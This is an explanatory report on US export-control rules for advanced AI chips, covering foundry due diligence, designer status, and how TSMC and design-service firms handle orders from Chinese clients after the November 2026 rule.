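The reporting periods end on 31 January, 30 April, 31 July and 31 October, and each report is due within 30 days. BIS gave slightly different due dates in the preamble to the rule, such as 31 August instead of 30 August. The first period starts on 15 January 2025 in the regulation but on 31 January in the preamble.

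No particular person has to sign the report. The regulation requires the foundry to email it to BIS, and the vetting form has no signature line. The designer supplies much of the information but doesn't file the report. The EAR separately prohibits misrepresentation to BIS, even in an unsigned report.

BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while many more design them. Officials can therefore see all of a foundry's smaller customers in one place. They can also check names against licence applications, intelligence or another foundry's report, none of which TSMC has.

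Even so, the information comes late. Chips that TSMC sold on 1 November 2026 would first appear in a report due four months later, on 2 March 2027. If BIS left the reporting schedule unchanged, that will also be the first report to cover orders made after the new rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a summary of the rule, mentions no change to the schedule.

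BIS doesn't seem to have expected much work on each filing. In January 2025 it estimated that the new paperwork related to authorized and approved designers would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours a year, or less than 14 minutes each. That is enough time to fill in a form but far too little to trace an owner through three countries, though the estimate covers several kinds of submission and may exclude the research behind them.

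The reports don't cover approved designers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already vetted and listed. They will probably cover fewer companies over time. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date on which authorized status becomes temporary from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer has authorized status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

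### TSMC's November 2026 guidance

TSMC has reportedly gone further than the form. A Reuters story, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that new TSMC guidance required closer scrutiny of five things:

- where the customer operates
- its parent companies
- its major shareholders
- the company that packages the chips
- the shipping route

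The checks also cover orders placed through overseas subsidiaries or intermediaries, including companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A design-service firm's orders are therefore not exempt just because the firm is Taiwanese.

Reuters based its description of the guidance on its sources' accounts. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied it, telling Reuters on 20 November that it would comply with the new US rules as applicable and that it didn't comment on market rumours.

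The check on major shareholders is the clearest addition. The vetting form covers parents, subsidiaries and ultimate beneficial owners, so it could omit a Chinese investor with a 20% stake in a chip designer unless the investor controlled the designer in some other way. Checking major shareholders would alert TSMC to that investor, though a 20% stake alone wouldn't make it the designer's ultimate parent.

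The new rule gave TSMC several reasons to tighten its checks. BIS now looks separately at where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and National Law Review advised foundries to recheck their customers on both. A Chinese company's design subsidiary in Tokyo would fail only the check on its parent, and a foreign company's design subsidiary in Shanghai would fail only the check on location.

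According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also states in the rule's preamble that an existing control on advanced chips for Chinese companies covers direct and indirect purchases on their behalf, and always has. On that reading, the control can still apply to chips delivered to a design-service firm in Taipei if the firm is buying them for a Chinese client. BIS advised companies that had broken the control to disclose the violation voluntarily.

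Checks this broad can slow orders for non-Chinese designers too. TSMC held back some of their shipments that month, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), though TSMC hadn't confirmed it. The article also quoted the rule's summary, which requires foundries to perform "robust due diligence on their customers" but leaves the foundry to decide what that involves.

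### Who has to know what when a service firm places the order?

A turnkey order spreads knowledge of the client among at least three companies. The table describes what each would normally learn, though contracts vary.

| Company | What it learns in the course of the order | What it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Design-service firm | The client's contract, payments and delivery address, and usually the chip's clock speed and power | Who owns the client, and who will buy or use the chips |
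| Foundry | The layout, process, die area, number of wafers and address of the packager | Who the service firm's client is, who owns it and who will use the chips |
| Packager | The number of dies and memory stacks in each package, and where the finished chips go next | Who designed the chip and who will use it |

The foundry can't rely entirely on the service firm to identify the client. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2025 that a foundry may not classify a chip solely on the word of the end user or another party. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a foundry or packager is a controlled data-centre chip, and overcoming this presumption now often depends on who designed the chip. TSMC therefore needs the client's name, location and ultimate parent, even though the service firm pays the bill.

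A service firm that sends finished chips from Taiwan to a client abroad is re-exporting them, and it needs a licence if the chips are under US control and the destination or client requires one. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, according to the rule as quoted by the Semiconductor Industry Association, so the service firm has to classify the chip by its actual performance, which it usually knows from the layout work.

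The vetting form doesn't quite fit this arrangement because it is written about the designer. A service firm that only buys the wafers would appear as one of the "other parties" to the transaction. To answer the question about payments from third countries properly, TSMC needs the service firm to tell it where the money came from, because the client pays the service firm, which then pays TSMC from its own account. The quarterly report covers chips sold "to" the designer, but on a turnkey order TSMC sells them to the service firm. I think BIS would still expect TSMC to report them, since the report has a separate entry for the chip's designer, but the wording is ambiguous.

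Less is known about how the Taiwanese design-service firms screen clients. Alchip named customers to TSMC in 2021 to get scarce wafers, not necessarily as part of a compliance check, and with Phytium it relied on what the client told it. GUC's 2024 statement about HBM customers suggests that it tracks where clients are and what they are making, but doesn't explain how it checks what they tell it.

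I know of no published account of how either firm verifies a client's owners, payers and eventual buyers, although their compliance or sustainability reports may cover some of this. Neither firm was on BIS's original list of approved designers, so neither had been through the vetting that listing involves.

### A hypothetical order from Yokohama

Suppose a company in Yokohama, Company J, has 15 employees and says it has designed an AI accelerator for Japanese data centres. A Taiwanese design-service firm, Firm T, does the layout and orders 1,000 wafers from TSMC, enough for 50,000 chips if 50 on each wafer work. Company J secretly belongs to Company C in Shenzhen, which is on no US list. TSMC asks Firm T who the designer is, and Firm T names Company J and passes on Company J's answers to the vetting form.

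In the simplest case, Company C owns Company J through a holding company in Singapore. Company J has a working website, a valid address and a Japanese phone number, so it passes the legitimacy questions. It also passes the list screening, because no company in the group is on a list. The ownership question leads TSMC to Company C if TSMC obtains Company J's shareholder list and then the holding company's. Because its ultimate parent is Chinese, Company J can't be an authorized designer, and the order stops unless BIS grants a licence.

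The case is harder if a Japanese founder holds all the shares on paper and Company C controls the business through a private agreement. Company registers would show a Japanese company with a Japanese owner, and TSMC's check on major shareholders would not reveal Company C. Company C's control might still count legally, since Holland & Knight reads a note on data centres in the November 2026 rule as making control, as well as ownership, relevant to identifying the ultimate parent. But TSMC could act on the agreement only if it learned of it.

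The order would still look odd, because 50,000 accelerators and the design work behind them are a lot for a company with 15 employees. The quantity and the design work would each justify a "yes" on the form. TSMC could then ask for contracts with the Japanese data centres and contact those customers directly. If Company J refused to name them, that would be another red flag.

Firm T could notice other warning signs that TSMC would learn about only if Firm T reported them. The engineering fees might come from an account in Shenzhen, or Company J might ask for delivery to a freight forwarder. Firm T's engineers would also spend months sending technical questions to whoever wrote the chip's logic. If the answers always came from people in Shenzhen, the engineers would have good reason to suspect that Company J wasn't the real designer.

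Suppose Company J really is a Japanese-owned designer with its own engineers, and a year after delivery it decides to sell 10,000 of the chips to Company C. Every answer on the form would have been true when TSMC received it. Company J would probably need its own licence for the sale, but BIS would learn from the quarterly reports only that a Japanese designer had bought 50,000 chips. TSMC might learn of the resale only if somebody took apart one of Company C's servers and recognised the die.

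## What did the January 2025 rule ask of chip designers, and where does a design-service firm fit in it?

In its January 2025 rule, BIS asked chip designers to state how powerful their chips are, because a foundry can't easily work out performance from a layout. A foundry could rely on that statement only if the designer was on a US list, or had its headquarters in an acceptable country and no Chinese ultimate parent. This suits a company like Nvidia, which designs its own chips and orders them under its own name. Turnkey orders fit the rule badly because it doesn't define "designer", and a Chinese client and a Taiwanese design-service firm may both count as one.

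### The presumption

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packager shipping an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls in category 3A090.a and is "designed or marketed for datacenter". If the company can't rebut this presumption, it must meet every licence requirement for a 3A090.a chip, whatever the chip's actual performance.

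The presumption covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. It therefore includes phone processors and car chips as well as AI accelerators. Chips made at 28 nanometres are normally outside it, so the rule probably had little effect on the consumer products that GUC reportedly makes on mature processes for its main Chinese clients.

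The data-centre wording matters most for chips made for cars and consumer goods, because a foundry can't use the 2023 exemption for them while it has to presume that they are data-centre products.

The licence requirements for a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a depended on another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same week. Because of that rule, the January text as published required a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Between those dates, only the older requirements still mattered, for shipments to China and certain other countries and for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent.

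### Three ways to rebut it

The January 2025 text gave foundries and packagers three ways out:

1. An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures show that the chip is not in 3A090.a.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is under a transistor limit.
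3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

The packaging routes don't depend on who designed the chip. In January 2025 even a Chinese designer could use them, provided the chip was small enough. The limits apply to the whole package, so the foundry or packager adds up every die in it made at 16/14 nanometres or below. The total must be below these figures:

| Shipment completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
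|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion (the text gives no separate figure) |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The 2028 row looks like a drafting slip. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last until the 40 billion limit replaced it, but the wording covers only shipments "completed in 2027". A second slip is that one paragraph of the regulation, read literally, would have foundries presume control over packages with fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS's preamble to the rule correctly applies the presumption to packages that exceed the limit.

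At the invented density used earlier, 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches 30 billion transistors with about 333 square millimetres of advanced silicon. Multiplying density by area can greatly overstate the true count, so for borderline chips a foundry or packager may count the transistors by running standard design-verification tools on the layout file.

Even a transistor count taken from the layout can be disputed, because the regulation doesn't make clear whether "dummy" transistors count. These do no computing and only help the manufacturing steps work evenly across the die. The regulation refers to "both active and passive" transistors, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exclude dummies.

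The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A batch may contain only a few hundred dies of each design, but the foundry has to rebut the presumption for every design on the wafer. Small clients of design-service firms probably use these wafers, so their paperwork begins well before they have a product to sell.

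BIS published a list of 24 approved packagers, including ASE, Amkor, Powertech, UMC and TSMC. BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* still opened with the same names in June 2025. SPIL, the packager in SemiAnalysis's account of the Faraday memory shipments, isn't named, but it belongs to ASE. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule didn't specify whether an approved packager's subsidiaries are approved too.

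BIS thought most orders would pass one of these tests. It estimated that the rule would lead to 375 extra licence applications a year, and wrote that designers in the eligible countries account for the vast majority of advanced foundries' revenue.

### Approved and authorized designers

An approved IC designer is a company that BIS has vetted and named on a public list. To get there, the company emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion, in which it must describe:

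- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures
- any ties to governments or armed forces
- the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance and known end uses
- how it will keep records

Someone with authority to bind the company signs a promise to follow the rule, and the company agrees to let US officials inspect its sites.

The End-User Review Committee, the group of government departments that decides on Entity List additions, then reviews the application. It considers the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies and the export controls of its home country. A company can't be approved if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wrote that such companies could come under pressure to give foundries false information. A company that is refused faces no formal penalty and can apply again.

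An authorized IC designer doesn't need BIS's approval, at least for now. Until the end of 2026 it has to meet three conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in the US Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and members of international export-control arrangements.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters in one.
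- It has agreed to give the foundry the information for the vetting form and the quarterly reports to BIS.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that there is no list of authorized designers, only these criteria. A foundry therefore judges for itself whether a customer qualifies. The lack of a list also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many Taiwanese firms rely on the status.

The country test excludes some designers with no Chinese connection. Holland & Knight points to Israel, whose chip designers can't become authorized and have to obtain approved status instead. Singapore is also outside both country groups, so a Singaporean designer is in the same position even if all its owners are local.

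### Which Taiwanese firms are on the list?

The original list had 33 designers, most of them American. MediaTek and Realtek were the only Taiwanese companies on it, and none were from mainland China. Both Taiwanese companies were still listed in a May 2025 copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*.

Alchip, GUC and Faraday were not on the original list or in the May 2025 copy, and BIS does not appear to have announced adding any of them since. They meet the country test for authorized status because they are headquartered in Taiwan, but it isn't public whether they have claimed that status or applied for approval.

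Broadcom and Marvell, both approved designers, compete directly with the Taiwanese design-service firms. They sell their own chips and also design custom chips for cloud companies, as Alchip does. Their approved status may give them an advantage with young clients that BIS has not approved. The advantage is smaller with the biggest customers, because some of them are approved too. Amazon, thought to be Alchip's largest client, is an approved designer and can vouch for its own chips.

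TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China’s Order Shift* (February 2025), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, predicted that the list would redirect Chinese chip orders, benefiting Taiwan's approved designers and packagers. It also warned that Taiwan's other designers faced a deadline in 2026.

### The cut-off moved to 31 December 2026

Authorized status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026, but six days before that deadline BIS moved the cut-off to 31 December. After that date, the status depends on an application for approval and lasts 180 days.

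The Bureau of Industry and Security said it granted the extension because companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would bring in 75 more requests for advisory opinions and produce 20 more approved designers, which would lengthen the original list by more than half.

The date appears unchanged, as there is no mention of a change in the summary of the November 2026 rule or in the accounts of it by Holland & Knight and National Law Review. As of 4 December 2026, designers that rely on authorized status have 27 days left before it becomes temporary.

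On a literal reading, the 180-day clause can leave companies that apply early worse off. The 180 days run from the day a company submits its application, so a designer that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps its status until 29 June 2027. For one that applied on 1 June 2026, the 180 days would end on 28 November, and it would lose its status at the end of the year if BIS still hadn't decided by then.

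BIS describes the April change more generously, writing that applications must arrive by 31 December, "after which time, applicants may be considered authorized IC designers for 180 days". This suggests that everyone's 180 days begin at the deadline. It also suggests that nobody who applies later can become authorized, but the regulation sets no such limit. Under the regulation, a Taiwanese start-up founded in 2027 could apply and have authorized status for 180 days while it waited.

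### Who is the designer when two companies make the chip?

Suppose a company in Shanghai writes the logic for a chip, and Alchip does the layout, buys the wafers and delivers the finished parts. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC may rely on performance figures if "the designer" of the chip is approved or authorized. The rule added five definitions to the EAR, including "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT", but did not define "designer", so the term could mean the client, the firm that did the layout, or whoever placed the order.

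The rule's purpose supports treating the client as the designer. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies in China and similar countries from "attempting to place orders through entities that might misrepresent" their chips. If hiring a Taiwanese layout firm made that firm the designer, the test of headquarters and parents would catch only Chinese companies that did their own physical design or hired someone equally ineligible, and many did neither. The client also normally owns the logic and the finished layout, and chooses how much computing power to pay for.

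The layout firm has a reasonable claim to attest to a chip's performance. BIS valued first-hand knowledge, explaining that a company can't attest to the performance of chips it hasn't designed, assembled, tested or packaged itself. The layout firm has such knowledge. It can calculate a chip's TPP without asking the client, because it can count the multiply-accumulate units in the netlist and knows the clock speed from its timing checks. For example, a chip with 100,000 such units running a billion times a second performs 100 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. If the numbers are 8 bits long, its TPP is 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600.

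The design-service firm's share of the work also varies from job to job. In spec-in work, the client supplies little more than a list of requirements, and the firm's engineers may write the logic too. The client is then hardly the designer in the ordinary sense. But if whoever does the design work counts as the designer, a Chinese client could become eligible simply by paying the firm to do more of it.

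The argument for treating whoever placed the order as the designer rests on descriptions of the ordinary transaction. WilmerHale summarises the designer route as applying when "the export is to" an approved or authorized designer. BIS wrote that the changes mainly concern a foundry that sends chips to a designer or a packager, and its quarterly reports count chips sold "to" the authorized designer. These descriptions assume that the customer and the designer are the same company. Applied to a turnkey order, they would make the design-service firm the designer because it bought the wafers, even if it did no engineering. WilmerHale was probably using shorthand for the common case, since the regulation refers to the chip's designer, not its buyer.

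Those reports have a separate entry for each chip's designer, which is weak evidence for the opposite reading. The drafters may have been thinking of cases where the buyer and the designer are different companies, or they may just have repeated themselves.

Official guidance doesn't resolve the question. BIS (2022) told foundries to refuse an order or apply for a licence if they know that a company on the Entity List is hiding its part in the order behind another company. The Shanghai company in this example isn't on any list, and Alchip isn't disguising it. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked about subsidiaries, test chips and dummy transistors, but not about design-service firms.

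The answer has a limited effect, because a designer's statement can only clear a chip that really is outside 3A090.a. If the chip is inside the category and a Chinese company is buying it, even indirectly, BIS's position is that it needs a licence whoever designed it. The definition determines whose word TSMC may accept that a chip is below the limits, which is also the claim a dishonest client would most want to make.

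| Who counts as the designer | Whose performance figures TSMC may accept | Effect on an honest chip for a Chinese client |
|---|---|---|
| The client | None, because a Chinese client is ineligible | Only the packaging routes remain |
| The firm that did the layout | The design-service firm's, if it is authorized or approved | The firm can clear a chip of any size |
| The company that placed the order | The buyer's, if it is authorized or approved | A turnkey buyer can clear the chip without having designed any of it |

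The client seems to be the designer whenever it supplies the logic, because other readings make the parent test easy to avoid. The rule doesn't settle who the designer is in spec-in work. A cautious foundry could treat both the client and the design-service firm as designers and require both to qualify. TSMC's reported guidance of November 2026, which extends its checks to orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, is consistent with that approach, though it doesn't show how TSMC interprets "designer".

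Counting the layout firm as the designer could also hurt that firm. An authorized designer must not be "located in" China, and Alchip has had engineers there for years. A foundry would have to decide whether the location that counts is the company's head office or the subsidiary whose staff did the layout. If it is the subsidiary, a chip that Alchip's Shanghai office laid out for an American client could have an ineligible designer, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

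A definition that guarded against Chinese clients would also affect some companies that nobody suspects. An Israeli start-up that can't be authorized, for example, would benefit if GUC's word counted instead of its own, and such a definition would remove that convenient option.

### Three hypothetical chips

The three chips below and their numbers are invented. Each has a density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre and ships in mid-2026, when the January 2025 rule still applied with its extended cut-off.

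| | US start-up, with GUC | Chinese carmaker, with Alchip | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent, with a Taiwanese design-service firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Data-centre AI | Driver assistance | Data-centre AI |
| 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second | 150 trillion | 175 trillion | 90 trillion |
| TPP | 2,400 | 2,800 | 1,440 |
| Advanced silicon | 500 mm² | 350 mm² | 600 mm² (two dies) |
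| Performance density | 4.8 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Approximate transistors | 45 billion | 31.5 billion | 54 billion |
| HBM in the package | Yes | No | Yes |

The American start-up's chip has too many transistors for either packaging route, so only the designer's statement can overcome the presumption that the chip is in 3A090.a. The start-up is an authorized designer because it has its headquarters in California, has American owners and agrees to give TSMC the required information. Its datasheet shows a TPP below 4,800 and a density below 5.92, which overcomes the presumption and puts the chip in the lower category, 3A090.b. The licence requirement for that category doesn't cover shipments to the United States. GUC has its headquarters in Taiwan and could also qualify as authorized, so it doesn't matter here which of them counts as the designer.

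To stay authorized after 31 December 2026, the start-up must have applied for approved status by that date. If BIS takes more than 180 days to decide, TSMC can no longer rely on the start-up's datasheet. No other route is available because the package contains 45 billion transistors.

The Chinese carmaker's chip would fall under 3A090.a if it were for data centres, because its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92. It is exempt as a car chip with a TPP under 4,800, but only if TSMC rebuts the presumption that it is for data centres. TSMC cannot rely on the carmaker's statement to do this because the carmaker is headquartered in China.

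The quick estimate of 31.5 billion transistors is just over the limit, but TSMC gets 28 billion when it runs the verification tools on the layout. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can attest to that count and rebut the presumption, regardless of who designed the chip.

If the carmaker adds more processor cores and the true transistor count rises to 33 billion, neither packaging route works in 2026. If the carmaker is the designer, TSMC must treat the chip as 3A090.a and needs a licence to send it to China. If Alchip is the designer and is authorized, it could supply the performance figures instead. But the rule requires only TPP and performance density, and for this chip those figures alone point to 3A090.a. Alchip would have to add that the chip is for cars, and it isn't clear that TSMC could rely on that part of the statement.

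Under the January 2025 text, the 33-billion-transistor chip would have passed in 2027, when the limit for chips without HBM was to rise to 35 billion. Read literally, the text would have blocked it again in 2028. The carmaker can no longer count on the 2027 increase, because the November 2026 rule closed the packaging routes to designers in China unless they are approved or authorized.

No statement would help with a much faster chip, such as one that performs 350 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second. Its TPP would be 5,600, which would put it in 3A090.a whatever its purpose. Li Auto's M100 is well above that speed, according to its advertised performance.

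The Singapore subsidiary's chip has a TPP below every threshold in 3A090, so on its real performance it needs no licence as an advanced chip. But the subsidiary can't vouch for it, because the subsidiary is in Singapore, which is outside the eligible countries, and its ultimate parent is in China. The Chinese parent also prevents it from applying for approved status. TSMC can't use a packaging route either, because the package has 54 billion transistors. TSMC therefore has to presume that the chip is in 3A090.a, and because of the Chinese parent it needs a licence even to deliver the chip in Singapore.

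If the Taiwanese firm that did the layout counts as the designer and is authorized, it could state that the TPP is 1,440, and TSMC could ship the chip. That would be the right outcome for this chip. But if the true TPP were 5,000, the only company vouching for the 1,440 figure would be a contractor that the Chinese group was paying.

Under the January 2025 text, the subsidiary could also avoid the question by selling the two dies in separate packages. Each would have 27 billion transistors, under the limit even with HBM, and TSMC or an approved OSAT could attest to the count. BIS considered it very unlikely that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip, so it let the packager clear such a chip regardless of who owned the designer. Since 19 November 2026, that route has been closed to the subsidiary because its parent is Chinese.

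## What can a Chinese designer still order from TSMC after the November 2026 rule?

A Chinese designer can still have chips made at TSMC on 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as the chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. At 16 nanometres and below, it generally needs a US export licence. These limits come from TSMC guidance that two unnamed people described to Reuters. They follow the US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, but don't match it exactly.

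The rule is best known for restricting foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also changed how a foundry or packager must treat a chip designed by a Chinese company. BIS also used it to explain when a Taiwanese firm's purchase counts as a purchase for a Chinese client.

### Small chips no longer pass on size

Since January 2025 TSMC has had to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in category 3A090.a, the one for the most powerful data-centre chips. A Chinese designer couldn't vouch for its own chip, but TSMC or an approved packager could clear a small one by attesting to its transistor count. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS has withdrawn both of these packaging routes where the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, any of these places:

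- Country Group D:1, which the US government lists for national security reasons
- Country Group D:4, which it lists over missile technology
- Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion

China is in all three country groups. TSMC now generally can't treat a chip as uncontrolled if its designer is from a country in any of these groups, unless the designer is approved or authorized. No Chinese company qualifies for either status.

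A hypothetical phone processor shows how far the rule reaches. It performs 20 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 20 × 8 = 320, a fifteenth of the 4,800 threshold. It has 90 million transistors per square millimetre and an area of 110 square millimetres, so it contains about 10 billion transistors, a third of the old limit. Until 18 November, TSMC could package the chip, attest to its transistor count and ship it to China without a licence. Now TSMC must treat it as a data-centre chip, because no one is still eligible to vouch for it.

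BIS has evidently changed its mind about small chips. In January 2025 it thought a chip under the transistor limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Under the new rule, a low transistor count and the absence of HBM no longer prove that a chip isn't for high-performance computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. In its summary, BIS says it wants "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced production in third countries.

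Korean coverage put more weight on concealment. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) called the approved-packager route a "fast track" that chipmakers used for orders from fabless companies in third countries, and reported that Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies there. The January 2025 rule did leave that opening, since a packager could clear a small chip without asking who owned its designer.

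The Vanguard USA, which quotes part of the regulation, says the presumption covers chips that meet certain transistor-count criteria. Taken alone, that could mean the presumption never covered the smallest chips. TSMC doesn't seem to rely on such an exemption, since phone processors are reportedly among the chips it has stopped shipping.

### A licence for every destination

BIS also added a licence requirement to section 744.23 of the EAR that depends on who designed the chip. If a chip is in 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved nor authorized, a foundry or packager needs a licence to send it anywhere. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's article *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* also describes the requirement as applying to exports to any country.

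This matters for turnkey orders because TSMC may never send such a chip to China itself. It may deliver the chip to a packager in Taiwan, which hands it to the design-service firm that bought it. A licence requirement based only on destination would apply when the design-service firm exported the chip to China. The new requirement can also apply to the earlier deliveries because, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

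It still matters who counts as "the designer." Suppose a Shanghai company writes a chip's logic and Alchip does the layout. TSMC needs a licence if the Shanghai company is the designer, but this requirement doesn't apply if the designer is Alchip and Alchip has authorized status. National Law Review's account of the foundry provisions contains no new definition of "designer." A cautious foundry will treat the Shanghai company as the designer.

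The rule can also restrict companies with no Chinese connection. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved. Singaporean designers with local owners face the same problem, and the rule has removed their packaging routes for small chips.

The rule makes the deadline of 31 December 2026 matter more to Taiwanese and Japanese designers. An unlisted designer that hasn't applied for approval by then loses its authorized status. Before November, this would have had little effect on chips delivered at home, because BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. From January, TSMC would need a licence to deliver that designer's 3A090.a chips even in Taipei or Tokyo. It would also need one for a less powerful chip with too many transistors for the packaging routes, because it would have to presume that the chip was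 in 3A090.a.

### What does buying "for" a Chinese company mean?

Since October 2023, section 744.23 has also required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS says this control also applies if a Chinese company was the purchaser, "directly or indirectly". A company could have read the requirement as covering only whoever received or used the chips, but Holland & Knight quotes BIS as writing that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments destined to such companies as consignees or end users.

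The difference affects a design-service firm when the chips don't go to China. The example in the table is a chip that is actually in 3A090.a, designed by a company in Shanghai, assuming that Mexico as a destination doesn't itself require a licence.

| Arrangement | If "for" covers only the recipient or user | On BIS's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A Taiwanese firm buys the chips and delivers them to the Shanghai client in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
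| The Taiwanese firm delivers them to an assembler in Mexico, and the Shanghai client sells the finished servers to Mexican companies | Probably no licence | Licence needed, because the Shanghai client bought the chips indirectly |
| A Mexican company buys the chips for its own use and with its own money | Probably no licence | Probably no licence under this control, but the November requirement on designers now applies |

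The Mexican assembler matters most for past orders. If such a shipment took place in 2024 without a licence, BIS holds that it broke the law at the time. The Taiwanese firm would be the most exposed because it re-exported the chips. TSMC's exposure would depend largely on what it knew about the firm's client. BIS advises companies to disclose their violations voluntarily, which normally counts in their favour when it sets a penalty.

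Several lawyers dispute BIS's claim that the control always meant this. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", and another article in National Law Review (2026) mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. But both mainly criticise BIS for treating rented computing power as a chip supplied "for" the company renting it. BIS's claim about purchasers is easier to defend, because a firm that buys chips with a client's money, to the client's design and for the client to sell, is buying them "for" the client in the ordinary sense of the word.

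Under BIS's reading, a past turnkey order can be a violation only if it was for advanced computing chips and BIS hadn't licensed it, so a design-service firm that had simple consumer chips made on an older process has nothing to disclose. There is no public sign that Alchip or Global Unichip (GUC) has made a disclosure or needs to, though companies usually disclose privately.

Taiwanese law may soon matter as well. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's economy ministry plans to align its export rules with the US foreign direct product rule, under a trade agreement with the United States. If the ministry does so, a Taiwanese firm could face penalties at home for an order that today breaks only US rules. Taipei has an incentive to act, because BIS says the Commerce Department will consider measures such as import restrictions against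 countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule.

### What TSMC and Samsung have reportedly stopped

TSMC has said very little in public. It told Reuters on 20 November that it knew about the new BIS rules and would follow them "as applicable", and that it doesn't comment on market rumours. Everything more specific comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

| Reported measure | Reported by | Basis |
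|---|---|---|
| TSMC halts affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers get US licences | Reuters | Two people familiar with the matter |
| TSMC generally limits affected Chinese designers to 28 and 40 nanometres, without HBM or advanced packaging | Reuters | TSMC guidance that the same two people had reviewed |
| TSMC and Samsung pause some deliveries to Chinese customers, including makers of consumer electronics | Financial Times | Several people briefed on the matter |
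| TSMC holds some shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviews compliance | Nikkei Asia | Unnamed sources |

The reports broadly agree and fit the rule, so the overall picture is credible, but they differ on who has to seek the licence. According to the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, customers obtain it, while Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, a summary of the Financial Times report, says the two chipmakers apply. Both may happen. A foundry can apply for its own shipment, and on a turnkey order the design-service firm might apply for its own re-export to China.

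The Financial Times described the rule as closing a route through independent packaging and testing companies. The intermediaries in that account are packagers, not design-service firms like Alchip, and they could attest to a chip's transistor count without placing the order or hiding anyone's identity. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) concludes that using an intermediary is no longer enough to avoid the need for a licence. Using a design-service firm is not enough either, because that alone was never a legal way around the control on chips for Chinese companies.

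Phone makers are among those affected. Asianet Newsable reports that TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, but it is unclear from its report which of their chips TSMC has held back. An industry insider told the Financial Times that US officials would probably license phone chips, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production.

Samsung is the other foundry outside China that a Chinese AI designer might have turned to. The Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance as Samsung customers but did not establish that Samsung had suspended shipments to either. The same rule applies to both foundries, so moving an advanced order from TSMC to Samsung wouldn't avoid the need for a licence.

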